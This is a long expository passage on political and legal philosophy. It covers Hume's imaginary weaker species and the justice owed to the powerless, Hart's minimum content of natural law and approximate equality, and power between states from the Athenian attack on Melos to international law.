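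Within these limits, the protection may be quite strict. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, argues that Hume's duties of humanity are no weaker than his duties of justice. Hume thought that a father must look after his children and that a rich man must share some of his surplus with people in need. Sugden thinks Hume considered the father's duty as strict as the duty to repay a debt. He suggests that Hume may have seen the British poor law, which required every parish to support its destitute, as a legal form of such duties. On this reading, the two kinds of duty differ in the feelings they come from. People disapprove of cruelty because they naturally feel for its victims, and of theft because they see the value of a general rule against it.

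Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, doubts that this would be enough. Hume thinks we can feel for any creature capable of feeling, but he expects most people to be actively kind only to those close to them. He admires people who do more but does not think everyone must. Humanity also does not require the strong to put the creatures' interests ahead of their own when the two conflict. It leaves the inequality in place, since even gentle masters keep their power over the creatures. Sugden's point about strictness does not remove this worry, because a strict duty is of little help to a creature whose master ignores it. A lender can take a defaulting borrower to court, but Hume says that compassion and kindness would be the creatures' "only check" on us.

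The philosopher Michael Ridge has a different worry about kindness. In *Hume, The Circumstances of Justice, and Paternalism* (2011), he argues that Hume's best reply to the usual objections commits Hume to an odious paternalism. In Ridge's example, as Zagorac describes it, travellers in an advanced spaceship find rational beings whose planet faces an ecological disaster. The travellers offer to take them to another planet where they would live just as well, but the beings refuse, so the travellers move them by force, for their own good. If we owe such beings only kindness, it is hard to explain what is wrong with this, since it saves their lives. The natural explanation is that they had a right to decide for themselves, but Hume says they have no rights against us.

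In a reply to Ridge, Pollock (2016) argues that Hume has a plausible moral reason for requiring paternalism here. On his interpretation, justice leaves the creatures out because they cannot feel the distress of depending completely on someone more powerful. Managing the lives of such beings would be less troubling. But Hume says only that they could not make us feel the *effects* of their resentment, which suggests that they would feel resentment. If they resented being moved, Ridge's objection would still apply.

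### Animals, Indians and women

Hume applies the thought experiment to three real cases. He says that our situation with regard to animals is "plainly" like this, and leaves it to others to decide how far animals have reason. His earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* calls it evident that animals think and reason as people do, so he probably did not mean to exclude them as irrational. But animals do resist. Bulls gore farmers and dogs bite. Zagorac reports a suggestion by Arthur Kuflik, who wrote a 1998 article on the three cases, that Hume meant animals cannot resist *effectively*. This seems right, since a bull that kills a farmer does not win better treatment for bulls. But it means comparing the power of groups rather than individuals, because an unarmed man is no match for a bull, and people control cattle only because they have fences, guns and one another's help.

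Hume next discusses American Indians. He writes that the great superiority of "civilized Europeans above barbarous Indians" "tempted us to imagine" that Europeans stood towards them as humans stand towards animals, and that Europeans threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The word "tempted" suggests that the Europeans were mistaken, so Hume seems to think they did owe the Indians justice. As Sugden notes, it is hard to know how he would have defended this. If they owed it because the Indians could fight back, the example fits his theory, but then the colonists were mistaken only about the balance of strength, and a more complete conquest would have made their excuse valid. If they owed it because the Indians were human beings, the Indians' strength did not matter.

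In *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, the Brazilian philosopher Maria Isabel Limongi (2025) reads the sentence as a criticism of Europeans. She points out that Hume asserts European superiority in his own voice but presents the comparison with animals as something Europeans imagined. In her view, Hume leaves the reader wondering who the barbarians were. The example also makes gentle usage look like a poor safeguard, because humanity was supposed to restrain people where justice did not, and the Europeans threw off both. The Europeans themselves also decided that the Indians were too weak to be owed justice, and they stood to gain land from that decision.

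The last case is women, who were never incapable of all resistance. Hume says that in many nations men have reduced women to a similar slavery, in which they can own nothing. Men acting together have enough bodily force everywhere to keep up this "severe tyranny", but women's "insinuation, address, and charms" commonly enable them to "break the confederacy" and share in the rights of society. Hobbes thought the weak could defeat the strong by confederacy, but here the strong need one to keep their control. A woman does not have to overpower men as a group if she can win over the men she lives with. Her power comes from a man's attachment to her, which is a form of dependence. Limongi adds a story from one of Hume's essays, in which the women of Scythia found their husbands drunk, chained them up and put out their eyes. Hume calls this barbarous but blames men for it, because tyranny provokes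 rebellion.

*The Humean Female* (1976) objects that Hume grants women the rights of society only out of humanity and because of their charms, and that he thinks men are generally the rightful proprietors of families. His account is also too optimistic as history, since marriage in the Britain of his day generally gave a husband control of his wife's movable property.

Limongi argues that none of the three cases fully matches the imaginary species, though animals come closest, followed by the Indians and then women. She thinks Hume has moved from asking how rules of justice begin to asking how far an existing system of rules can extend. The examples serve that purpose fairly well, since women gained inclusion by finding a way to affect the men who had excluded them. They do not help him show that people owe justice only to those who can make trouble for them. If men had owed women no justice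 before women broke the confederacy, Hume would have had less reason to call the earlier arrangement a tyranny. He could answer that tyranny is a failure of humanity. That answer would not work for the Indians, since he says that Europeans threw off restraints of justice in dealing with them, which implies that those restraints had applied.

### The solitary being

Hume then imagines that each human being could survive and reproduce alone, and that nature had cut off all contact between people. He writes that so solitary a being would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. Such beings might all be equally strong, so equal strength is not enough to make rules of justice useful. Mutual forbearance must also serve some purpose.

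Hume's case of the solitary beings changes both self-sufficiency and contact. If the beings never meet, rules between them would be pointless. But self-sufficient people who did meet could still hurt and rob one another, so they would have a use for a truce even though none needed anyone else's help. The case therefore does not show that justice requires mutual need when people are already a danger to each other.

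Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, uses the solitary being to reinterpret the weaker species. Hume usually tests a condition of justice by considering both extremes, as he does with plenty and famine. Cruise takes the solitary being to illustrate complete independence and the weaker species to illustrate complete dependence. On this reading, the condition for justice is interdependence, not equal strength. He points out that many animals are at least as strong as people, so a lack of physical strength cannot be what excludes them from justice. In his view, people need roughly equal abilities to communicate, to coordinate and to hold one another to account, and each side must have something to gain.

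This reading fits what Hume says next. He describes justice spreading from the family to a society of families, and then to several societies that trade with one another, in proportion to the breadth of people's views and "the force of their mutual connexions". He does not mention their relative strength. The reading fits his example of the weaker species less well. The masters gain from the creatures by commanding their obedience and taking any possessions they like, and masters who live off slaves may depend on them heavily. But the creatures cannot refuse, which is a kind of weakness even if it has little to do with physical strength.

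### What the *Treatise* leaves out

Hume had published his first account of justice in the *Treatise* (1739–40). The section on its origin, reprinted as Hume's *Justice and Property*, opens by comparing people with other animals. A lion needs a lot of meat, but it has the strength and speed to get it. Human beings have endless wants and limited means of satisfying them, and they make up the difference by living together. When Hume says that society raises man to an equality with his fellow creatures, he means animals such as lions and oxen rather than other people.

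In the *Treatise*, Hume says that justice comes *only* from people's selfishness and limited generosity, together with nature's scanty provision for their wants. He does not list equality of power or mention the weaker species there. Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, treats a measure of equality as a third condition that Hume added in the *Enquiry*, and takes it to mean the ability to make one's resentment felt.

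Several scholars think that the *Treatise* assumes this condition without stating it, and the text gives them some support. Hume says that I will leave another man in possession of his goods provided that he does the same for me, and he compares such conventions to two men who row a boat in time with each other without having promised to. A man strong enough to take what he likes and keep what he has does not need the proviso. The *Treatise* therefore seems to take for granted that anyone's possessions could be taken by anyone else. This assumption helps explain why people first made rules of property, but it does not settle whether they may later deny the protection of those rules to someone weaker.

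### Reid's objections and Hume's defenders

Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher who knew Hume's work well and rejected much of it, thought Hume's treatment of the weaker species was a good reason to reject his theory of justice. Reid argued in 1788 that Hume, like Hobbes, derives right from power, because he gives these creatures no rights on the ground that they cannot defend themselves. The comparison is a little unfair, since Hobbes thought that irresistible power entitles its owner to do anything, whereas Hume's masters have a duty to be gentle. But Reid's main point stands, because Hume denies rights to creatures that can reason and, presumably, suffer, only because they are weak.

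Reid also argued that people can wrong someone by attacking his body, family, liberty or reputation, as well as by stealing his goods or breaking a contract with him, and that Hume's account covered only goods and contracts. If Reid is right, the creatures lose less by being excluded from justice than it first appears. Limongi notes that Hume is discussing property in this passage and need not be denying the creatures a right to life. But Hume would then have no account of why it is unjust to maim an equal. Cruise thinks Hume's theory can be extended to cover threats and violence. That makes it a better theory of justice among human beings, but it makes the exclusion of the creatures harsher, since maiming one of them would then be cruel without being unjust.

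Another objection, which Cruise traces to Reid, is that resenting an injury, as opposed to merely disliking it, seems to involve thinking that someone has treated you unjustly. If so, Hume cannot use people's ability to make their resentment felt to explain where justice comes from, because resentment already presupposes an idea of justice. Hume may have a reply, since the *Treatise* treats resentment as a natural passion, a desire to see whoever hurt us suffer for it. A creature could have and act on that desire without any idea of justice.

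Hume's defenders often deny that self-interest is the basis of his argument. Barry and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum both took the passage to express a theory of mutual advantage, in which the strong owe the weak nothing because they have nothing to gain from them. Hope (2010) disagrees with both, arguing that Hume does not include mutual advantage in the circumstances of justice. Limongi agrees with Hope and cites Kuflik for a similar view. She points out that Hume thinks self-interest first led people to make rules of justice, but that keeping those rules is a virtue because they are useful to the public.

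They are right about what Hume says, but this makes his exclusion of the weaker species harder to defend. Self-interest would explain why powerful people would not bother with rules that protect creatures who cannot hurt them. Public utility explains it only if the creatures' welfare does not count as part of the public's. Zagorac reports Hope's further suggestion that Hume speaks of a different *species* because he thinks no such imbalance of power exists between human beings. This would limit the problem for Hume's theory, although newborn babies are human and also unable to resist.

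### Whether sympathy would bring them in

The creatures may gain more from Hume's psychology than from his discussion of justice. Sympathy, in his sense, is the process by which we take on the feelings of others. We see the signs of a passion in someone's face or behaviour and form an idea of it, which becomes lively enough to turn into the passion itself. Limongi concludes that no creature living among us could be completely unable to make us feel its resentment. That is true, but Hume more likely meant retaliation than shared distress by "the effects of their resentment". He already allows that we would share their distress, which is why he thinks we would have to treat them gently.

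Turning sympathy into justice also requires a rule. In Sugden's account of Hume's *Treatise*, people first respect one another's possessions because each gains if the others do the same. Then, in a larger society, where cheating is more tempting, a bystander who sees someone robbed shares the victim's distress and disapproves of the robber, and so people come to see theft as wrong. Taylor (2015), in *Justice, Sympathy and the Command of our Esteem*, likewise argues that in the *Treatise* sympathy extends our concern to everyone within the scope of the rules. Hume's creatures are outside that scope, so a bystander who watches a man carry off their nuts may feel sorry for them without thinking that he has broken any rule.

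But people could make a rule that includes them, and Sugden shows how this might work. His model is based on British working-class communities before the welfare state, where workers took up a collection for any workmate who fell ill. In each period one member is sick, and the others decide whether to contribute. A member who refuses to help someone in good standing loses his own good standing, and gets no help if he falls ill before he has contributed again. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf asked what would happen if some members could never contribute, for example because of a severe disability. In response, Sugden counts these members as always in good standing.

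In an invented example, a group has 21 members, and a different one is sick each week for 21 weeks. Each contribution takes 1 unit from the giver and is worth 2 to the sick person. Four members can never contribute. An able member receives 32 from 16 people when he is sick and gives 1 in each of the other 20 weeks, so he comes out 12 ahead. If the group refused to help the four, he would give in only 16 weeks and come out 16 ahead. Helping them leaves him 4 worse off than excluding them, but still much better off than with no scheme. If ten members could never contribute, he would only break even.

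The able members need some humanity to adopt the more generous rule, because self-interest alone would not lead them to choose it. Once the rule is in force, however, each of them has a selfish reason to follow it, because anyone who refuses to help a disabled member loses the help of the other able members. The disabled members therefore do not have to threaten anybody. Sugden does not think the relationship between the two groups is mutually advantageous, and he doubts it matters whether we call the rule one of justice or of humanity.

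The same device would work for Hume's creatures. People could grant them property and punish anyone who stole it, and each person would then have to respect the creatures' nuts for fear of his equals. Hume was therefore too quick to say that such rules could have no place between the two species. A rule can protect the powerless if the powerful can enforce it against one another. But it will last only as long as enough of the powerful want to keep it, and the creatures could not stop them from repealing it.

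Adam Smith, a close friend of Hume's, disagreed with him about where our sense of injustice comes from. Collison (2016), in *Parents, Politicians, and the Public*, quotes his objection that few people think about how useful justice is to society. Smith observed that nearly everyone, thoughtful or not, hates injustice and is glad to see it punished. He based justice on resentment, which, as AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Resentment* explains, included indignation at wrongs done to other people. Bystanders may therefore resent a wrong on behalf of a victim who cannot make his own resentment felt. Smith applied this to murder. The dead feel nothing and cannot retaliate, but we imagine the resentment the murdered man would feel and want his killer punished.

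The economists David Levy and Sandra Peart applied Smith's theory to Hume's creatures in *Sympathy and Approbation in Hume and Smith* (2004). They argue that Hume's sympathy operates among physical equals, while Smith's leads people to treat others as equals even when they are not. What Smith calls generosity could then take the place of justice for the creatures, although nobody would have a reason to make a contract with them.

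This protection is also unreliable, because it depends on bystanders being willing to imagine themselves in the victim's place, and the Europeans in Hume's example had persuaded themselves that they did not need to. But when bystanders feel no indignation on a victim's behalf, Smith can still say that they have failed to notice an injustice, whereas Hume has to say that there was none if the victim was weak enough.

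## Hart: approximate equality and the minimum content of law

Hume treated a degree of equality as one of the conditions that make rules of justice useful. Two centuries later, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the same fact to explain what any legal system has to contain. His argument is in *Laws and Morals*, the ninth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart was a legal positivist in the sense that he denied that laws necessarily satisfy the demands of morality, so he accepted that a wicked statute can still be law. But he disagreed with positivists such as the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who held that law could have any content. Hart thought that writers in the natural law tradition, who taught that reason can discover rules that human law must follow, had found something true but obscured it with metaphysics.

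### Survival and five truisms

Hart assumes only that most people, most of the time, want to go on living. This is a more modest premise than those of Aristotle and Aquinas, who held that the proper end of human life included cultivating the intellect (Aristotle) or knowing God (Aquinas). Hart regards the desire to live as a fact that could have been otherwise, but he thinks it has a special place in any discussion of law. Concepts such as danger, harm, need and disease would make no sense without it. Anyone who asks how people should live together already assumes that they want to live, since the question concerns arrangements for continued existence, not "those of a suicide club".

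Hart then adds five truisms about people and their world. People are vulnerable to bodily attack, so they need rules against killing and wounding. They are approximately equal in power, so they need mutual forbearance and compromise. Their altruism is limited, which places them between angels, who would not need rules of forbearance, and devils, who would destroy others at any cost to themselves and so could not keep such rules. Their resources are limited too, so they need some form of property, if only to stop others from trampling or eating a crop. Once they divide their labour, they also need a way to make binding promises. Finally, their understanding and strength of will are limited, so some will break rules that benefit them in the long run, and the rest need protection from them.

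Lagerspetz (2011) argues in *Hart's The Concept of Law as a Study in Social Philosophy* that this list closely follows Hume's conditions of justice. The two are close, but the *Treatise*, which Lagerspetz cites for the comparison, does not include equality.

Hart concludes that no society can last without some rules that protect persons, property and promises, which he calls the minimum content of natural law. The truisms give people who want to survive a reason to have these rules. They don't explain how the rules arose. Psychologists might discover that no legal code survives unless parents feed their infants in a certain way, but being fed well as a baby is nobody's reason for obeying the law. Without rules that protect them, people would have no reason to obey a legal system voluntarily, and unless some people obeyed voluntarily, nobody could force the rest to.

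The claim that rough equality explains why rules of justice exist therefore takes a different form in Hart than in Glaucon's story. Glaucon traces the rules to an original compact, while Hart needs only the fact that people who are roughly equal have good reason now to keep such rules in force.

Hart calls it a "natural necessity" that a legal system must forbid killing, meaning that this is true as long as human beings and their world keep the main characteristics they have now. It is neither true by definition, like the claim that bachelors are unmarried, nor a mere fact, like the fact that most countries drive on the right. It could cease to be true if human beings or their world changed enough, and Hart describes two ways this might happen.

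### Forbearance and sanctions

Hart grants that people differ in strength and agility, and even more in intellect. His truism is that no individual is so much more powerful than the others that he can, without cooperation, dominate them for more than a short period. "Even the strongest must sleep at times", and while he sleeps he loses his superiority. The truism is therefore consistent with a dictator who dominates others with the help of an army, and with a bully who wins every fight in a single day.

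Hart thinks that approximate equality, more than any other fact, makes it obvious why people need mutual forbearance. Leaving other people's goods alone is often irksome, but a person who has to sleep within reach of those he could rob gains a good deal in return.

Hart's sleeping strong man illustrates vulnerability. Skubik's *The Minimum Content of Natural Law* sets out a typical modern reading of Hume's version that also includes dependence. Hart, however, deals with people's need for one another's work separately, when he discusses scarce resources and the division of labour. On his account, a man could therefore be no one's approximate equal and still depend on others for food.

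In Hart's account, equality also makes punishment workable. Once a system of forbearance exists, some people will try to enjoy its protection while breaking its rules. If nobody could stop them, it would be foolish to keep the rules. Hart therefore thinks that the main purpose of sanctions is to guarantee that people who would obey willingly do not lose out to those who would not. Lagerspetz adds that even people who would all keep the rules if they trusted one another to do so may want sanctions, because sanctions remove the doubt.

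Sanctions can do this only if their supporters are stronger than the rule-breakers. Hart assumes that the benefits of forbearance are so plain that willing cooperators will normally outmatch "any likely combination of malefactors". Where people are roughly equal, a group's strength depends mostly on its numbers. If some people were vastly stronger than others, a few offenders might win, and trying to punish them might be as dangerous as leaving them alone.

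An invented example shows how much equality this takes. A village has 100 people, of whom 10 are offenders, and each offender is *k* times as strong as an ordinary villager. If strength simply adds up, the 90 cooperators outmatch the 10 offenders as long as *k* is less than 9. With 20 offenders the limit falls to 4, and with 40 it falls to 1.5. The villagers can therefore enforce their rules against people much stronger than themselves if the offenders are few. They can overcome even stronger offenders if they can catch them one at a time.

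The example is too optimistic because it treats strength and lawlessness as unrelated. On Hart's own account, very strong people have the least to gain from forbearance, so they are the most likely to break the rules. Inequality of power would then weaken the law's supporters and add to the number of their opponents.

### Giants and people with shells

Hart first imagines a world in which some men, whom he compares to giants among pygmies, are immensely stronger than the rest and need less sleep. Only the gap matters, whether these men are far above the present human average or everyone else is far below it. Such men might gain a great deal from aggression and little from forbearance.

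Hart expects some order even among people of very unequal strength. He thinks the weak would submit to the strong "on the best terms they could make" and live under their "protection" (the quotation marks are his). Since resources would still be scarce, several centres of power would form, each around its own strong man. These would go to war from time to time, but the risk of defeat might keep an uneasy peace, and they might accept some rules on matters that were not worth a fight. Hart thinks unequal states illustrate this better than giants do.

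The uneasy peace depends on there being several giants. Each has to worry about the others, so something like Hart's original argument gives them reason to show one another some forbearance. A single giant would have nobody to worry about, and the pygmies would be worse off under him because they could not threaten to move to a rival protector. Hart's account therefore supports a version of the terms claim, that relative strength shapes the content of the rules. It also suggests that what the weak get depends partly on how equal the strong are to one another.

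Hart also imagines people without their actual vulnerability. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, a Harvard lecture published three years before the book, Hart (1958) supposed that people became invulnerable to one another's attacks, "clad perhaps like giant land crabs" in impenetrable shells, and that their bodies could extract food from the air. Rules against violence and theft would then lose the necessary status they have for us. In the book, Hart adds that some animals already have shells that make them almost immune to attack by their own species. If humans became like them, one obvious reason for the commandment against killing would vanish.

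The people with shells are equal, since none of them can dominate any other. But their equality gives them no reason to forbid killing, because nobody can kill. Hart's argument for forbearance therefore needs both equality and vulnerability. If only a few people had shells, they could harm everyone else without being harmed in return, as in the case of the giants.

Skubik argues that Hart understated the importance of his truisms, and that they provide a logically necessary connection between law and morality rather than one that depends on how people happen to be. Hart's example of people with shells is a difficulty for this argument, because such people could presumably still have courts that dealt with broken promises, slander or noise at night, and many people would call that a legal system. Skubik could refuse to call it one, but Hart thought such disputes soon come to resemble a quarrel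 about whether chess without pawns would still be chess.

### A system that protects only some

Hart severely limits his own argument. To last, a society must offer mutual forbearance to some of its members, but not necessarily to all. Hart had already written in the Harvard lecture that a legal system could satisfy the minimum and still deny a vast population of slaves protection from violence and theft. Its judges might apply hideous laws with perfect impartiality. The rules would become a set of pointless taboos only if they protected nobody, not even the slave owners.

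In *Laws and Morals*, Hart observes that members of a dominant group may lose all sense that their slaves are human beings while remaining morally sensitive to one another. In his example from Mark Twain, Aunt Sally asks Huckleberry Finn whether a steamboat explosion hurt anyone. Huck answers that it hurt no one but killed a black man, and she replies that this was lucky, because sometimes people do get hurt. In such a society, the law may treat the killing of a slave as a waste of public resources or as damage to the master's property. Hart mentions Nazi Germany and South Africa as parallels close to his own time.

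Slavery is compatible with approximate equality because Hart's truism compares individuals. Suppose ten planters hold a hundred slaves on an island, and each slave is as strong and clever as each planter. Any slave could kill a planter while he slept, but the other nine would hunt the killer down, and every slave knows it. The planters can rely on one another because they share a law that protects their own lives, goods and promises. The slaves would probably win if all hundred rose together, but they have no weapons and no safe place to meet, and the first few to try would die.

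Hart says that the subject group may be large or small compared with its masters, depending on the masters' weapons, solidarity and discipline, and on how well their victims can organise. Approximate equality among the masters gives them a reason to treat one another justly, and the resulting trust makes them strong enough to oppress everyone else. Hart thinks the growth of legal institutions increases this danger. A society with legislators, courts and officials is more adaptable and efficient than one that relies on custom alone, but its rulers can also oppress people whose support they do not need, in ways that were not possible under custom.

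Hart rejects Hume's claim that people owe justice only to those whose forbearance they need. He thinks that denying basic protections to any human beings "willing to accept the corresponding restrictions" would violate principles that all modern states at least profess. His test is whether people are willing to keep the rules, regardless of whether they could cause trouble by breaking them. The test covers slaves, whose weakness explains how their masters can get away with excluding them but does not justify it. It does not obviously cover infants, who cannot accept restrictions.

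### Rule by mutual fear

Hart holds that at least some people must support a system willingly before anyone can use it to coerce the rest. Hume had made a similar point about tyrants, writing that the sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like beasts but had to lead his mamelukes, the soldiers who enforced his rule, by their opinion.

Lagerspetz reports a counterexample from Gregory Kavka and the sociologist Barry Barnes. A ruler has three subjects, who all want to be rid of him. Each obeys only because he believes that the other two obey willingly and would punish him if he refused. Together they could easily overthrow the ruler, but none of them knows this, so the ruler stays in power with no willing supporters.

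The ruler in this example need not be stronger than his subjects, and he sleeps as they do. He dominates them because each is mistaken about what the others think. Rough equality of strength therefore protects people from domination by one person only if they know enough about one another to use it.

Lagerspetz defends Hart by treating the need for willing support as a plausible conjecture about large modern societies, and the regime of mutual fear as an extreme case. Hart worked from typical cases rather than strict definitions, so his account can allow an exception. The defence is reasonable, because such a regime could collapse once the three subjects spoke frankly to one another. But a ruler who understood this would try to prevent it, and informers and censorship are not rare in history.

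### Whether survival is the right aim

Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor and Hart's main opponent on these questions, objected to Hart's starting point in *The Morality of Law* (Fuller 1969). He doubted that survival is the central aim of human striving, and cited Aquinas's remark that if a captain's highest duty were to preserve his ship, he would keep it in port forever. Fuller proposed communication as the central aim instead. He argued that people have survived because they can share knowledge and coordinate their efforts, but that communication is also "a way of being alive", and few would want to survive if it meant losing all meaningful contact with others.

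If Fuller is right, a very strong person might have a reason to deal fairly with the weak even though he has nothing to fear from them, because people who are terrified of him will seldom tell him what they think. This reason is not very secure, however, since he might be content to talk only with people as strong as he is. Hart chose the more modest aim of survival because he thought people's other purposes in living together are too varied and conflicting to support any further necessary content for law. Fuller's aim is more attractive, but an argument based on it has less force for people who do not share it.

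A different complaint is that survival explains too little. Sherwin (1986), in *Opening Hart's Concept of Law*, quotes the legal theorist Martin Krygier as pointing out that all societies have incest taboos and rules about marriage and descent, which the individual wish to survive that Hart relies on does not seem to explain. Hart can accept this, since he claims to have found only a minimum.

Survival and the law can also conflict. Skubik discusses the case of the *Mignonette*, a yacht that sank in the South Atlantic in July 1884, leaving four men in a lifeboat with almost no food. After about twenty days the captain, Thomas Dudley, with the agreement of the mate, Edwin Stephens, killed the seventeen-year-old Richard Parker, who was close to death from drinking seawater. The three survivors ate his body until a German ship rescued them. An English court rejected Dudley and Stephens's plea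 of necessity and convicted them of murder, but the Crown commuted their death sentences to six months in prison.

Parker was in the position of Hume's weaker species, since he was too ill to resist and the others had no reason to fear him, even while they slept. Food was also far scarcer than in ordinary life. Skubik cites the judge in an earlier American case, in which sailors had thrown fourteen passengers out of an overloaded boat. The judge said that law exists for "the ordinary exigencies of life". On that view, the ordinary law did not apply in the *Mignonette*'s lifeboat.

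The English judges disagreed, and Hart's argument is compatible with their view, because he justifies a general rule against killing, not each application of it. A boy who knew the crew might lawfully eat him if he fell ill would have less reason to go to sea. But this reply relies on the interests of future cabin boys. Most people would say Dudley wronged Parker himself, and the aim of survival does not explain why.

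### Prudence and obligation

Hart calls mutual forbearance the basis of both legal and moral obligation. Sherwin argues that Hart is not entitled to call it the basis of moral obligation. The wish to survive is self-interested, and Sherwin thinks it can support a command not to kill but not the judgement that killing is wrong. The same wish would equally support a convict who murders his executioner or a soldier who deserts in a just war.

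Sherwin also considers a more generous reading by the philosopher Barry Hoffmaster, who found a principle of fairness in Hart's worry about people who take the benefits of the system without bearing its burdens. On that reading, a cheat wrongs the people who restrained themselves for his benefit. Sherwin replies that the argument needs no such principle, because people who merely fear for their lives would have the same reason to want cheats punished. He is right about the argument as Hart states it. Adding fairness would improve the argument, but it would then no longer rest on approximate equality alone.

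In *Hart avec Kant*, Carlson raises a related objection based on Immanuel Kant's view that a moral person does what is right because it is right. Hart thought that a legal system exists only if its officials take the "internal point of view", which means that they use its rules as standards for judging their own and other people's conduct. Carlson argues that officials who do this follow the rules because they think it right, not out of prudence or habit. He concludes that law cannot exist without morality in Kant's sense.

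Hart rejects this account of officials' motives in the same chapter. He says people may accept a legal system out of long-term self-interest, concern for others, unreflecting tradition or a wish to do as others do, without thinking themselves morally bound by it. Prudence can therefore be enough for law. This answers Carlson if Hart is right about what acceptance involves, but it does not answer Sherwin, because even on Hart's view people can have every reason he describes and still lack a moral obligation.

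Cliteur (1999), in *Fuller's Faith*, describes Hart's position as "hypothetical" natural law and connects it with Kant's hypothetical imperative, a requirement that applies only to someone who has a certain aim. Hart tells people which rules they need if they want to survive. Someone vastly stronger than his neighbours may want to survive as much as anyone, but he can survive without their forbearance, so this reason for keeping the rules does not apply to him.

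Hart knew that rules may serve a purpose without being moral. Fuller claimed that principles of good lawmaking, such as making laws public and clear, form an inner morality of law. Hart replied, as Cliteur recounts, that poisoners have principles too, and that calling these "the morality of poisoning" would confuse efficiency with moral judgement. Rules that keep a group of slave owners safe from one another can likewise serve their purpose without being moral. In *H.L.A. Hart*, a sympathetic study by a fellow positivist, Kramer (2018) uses "the Rule of Law", with capitals, for a moral ideal that belongs to liberal democracy, and "the rule of law", in lower case, for what exists wherever there is a functioning legal system, including an authoritarian one. The planters on the island could have the rule of law in this lower-case sense without achieving the moral ideal.

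Hart thought that the slaves had a moral case. He wrote that people who get no protection from a legal system have no reason to obey it except fear, and have "every moral reason to revolt". That moral reason comes from a view he attributes to modern states, that all human beings are entitled to the same basic protections unless something more than other people's interests justifies a difference. He did not derive it from the five truisms, which at most explain why the planters need rules among themselves.

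## Unequal states: from Melos to international law

Hart thought that states illustrate the importance of approximate equality better than imaginary giants among pygmies do, because states have differed vastly in strength. Historical records also show how strong states have treated weak ones, so some of what Hart, Hobbes and Hume believed can be tested.

### The Athenians at Melos

In 416 BC, during their war with Sparta, the Athenians landed about 3,400 soldiers on Melos, a small island in the Aegean. The Melians were Spartan colonists who had refused to join the Athenian empire, and they had stayed neutral until the Athenians plundered their land. Before attacking, the Athenian generals sent envoys to talk with the island's leaders. Thucydides presents these talks as a dialogue in *The Peloponnesian War*.

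The Athenian envoys begin by ruling out appeals to justice. They will not pretend that they earned their empire by defeating the Persians, and they expect the Melians not to plead that they have done Athens no wrong. They say both sides know that "right, as the world goes, is only in question between equals in power", and that otherwise the stronger side does what it can and the weaker side has to bear it. The envoys offer to let the Melians keep their land if they submit and pay tribute.

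Since the Athenians have barred them from talking about justice, the Melians appeal to Athenian interests. They argue that the Athenians should not destroy "our common protection", the custom of letting people in danger appeal to what is fair, because the Athenians will need it themselves if their empire falls. They also warn that an attack on one neutral state will lead the others to expect the same treatment and side with Athens's enemies. They say they also trust in the gods and in the Spartans, who would be ashamed to abandon their own colonists.

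The envoys reply that they worry less about Sparta than about revolts by their own subjects. Those subjects assume that any independent state is strong and that the Athenians leave it alone out of fear. They would take friendship with Melos as a sign of Athenian weakness. The envoys add that the Spartans will not cross a sea that the Athenians control.

The Melians refused to submit, and the Athenians besieged them. The Melians twice captured part of the siege lines, but reinforcements arrived from Athens, there was treachery inside the town, and the Melians surrendered the following winter. The Spartans never came. The Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery, and sent 500 colonists to live on the island.

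The Melians could do the Athenians a little harm, which made them less helpless than Hume's imaginary species, but this did not save them. The Athenians were vulnerable too, and their fear that their subjects might join forces against them made them harsher towards Melos. Hobbes and Hart expected vulnerable people to see that mutual forbearance would make them safer, but the Athenians thought that sparing Melos would make them less safe, because their subjects were watching. A strong party that is vulnerable to many weaker ones may have a reason to make an example of one of them.

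Thucydides does not say whether he agrees with the envoys, though people often quote them as if they spoke for him. The envoys want a surrender without a siege. Their remark about equals in power concerns when people raise questions of right, "as the world goes", rather than when an action is wrong. Someone can accept it as a description of how powerful states behave and still consider the massacre a terrible injustice. The remark supports the claim that rough equality gives states a motive to act justly, but not the claim that the Athenians owed the Melians nothing.

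The envoys come closer to justifying themselves when they say that gods and men rule wherever they can "by a necessary law of their nature". If the Athenians could not have acted differently, it would be hard to blame them. But nothing in their nature forced them to kill the Melian men who had surrendered. Their envoys had spent the whole conversation comparing policies, and had told the Melians that the most successful people are moderate towards their inferiors.

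The Melians' warning proved better founded than their hopes. The historian Xenophon records that when Athens lost the war in 404 BC, its people feared suffering what they had done to the Melians and others. Some of Sparta's allies wanted to destroy the city, but the Spartans refused, saying they would not enslave people who had served Greece so well in its time of greatest danger. This was the service against Persia that the Athenian envoys had declined to mention at Melos. The Spartans may also have wanted Athens as a check on Thebes.

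### Why Hobbes found war between states more bearable

Hobbes translated Thucydides in 1628, more than twenty years before he published *Leviathan*. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he describes sovereigns as always in "the state and posture of gladiators", with guns along their frontiers and spies in one another's countries. This is war by his definition, but he thinks it does not cause the misery of a war between individuals, because sovereigns "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects", who can plant a field behind a guarded frontier and expect to harvest it.

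States are also less vulnerable than people, since they do not sleep and a single attacker cannot destroy one. The argument for accepting a common ruler is therefore much weaker for states than for individuals, which helps explain why states have never accepted one.

Hobbes compared sovereigns to gladiators and said that their readiness for war upholds their subjects' industry. But gladiators usually face opponents who can hurt them, so the comparison suits the kings of France and Spain better than the Melians, whose defences failed within months and whose industry was lost with them. Hobbes could not even have called the massacre unjust, since Athens and Melos had neither a covenant nor a common power over them.

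### Hart on sanctions and atomic weapons

In *Laws and Morals*, Hart argues that disparities in power between states have for centuries made organised sanctions impossible and confined international law to matters that do not affect "vital" issues. Unlike villagers who band together against a thief, states that unite to punish a great power may lose, or may win only after a war that does more damage than the original offence.

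Hart's next chapter, on international law, adds that states need sanctions less than individuals do. Payandeh (2010) explains why in *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*. Individuals have many opportunities to injure one another, and natural deterrents are not enough to stop them. Violence between states is much more public, other states may join in, and nobody can be sure how a war will end. These risks already deter states from fighting, and sanctions would add little because the strongest states could defy them. Hart therefore thought that international rules could be binding law without organised sanctions.

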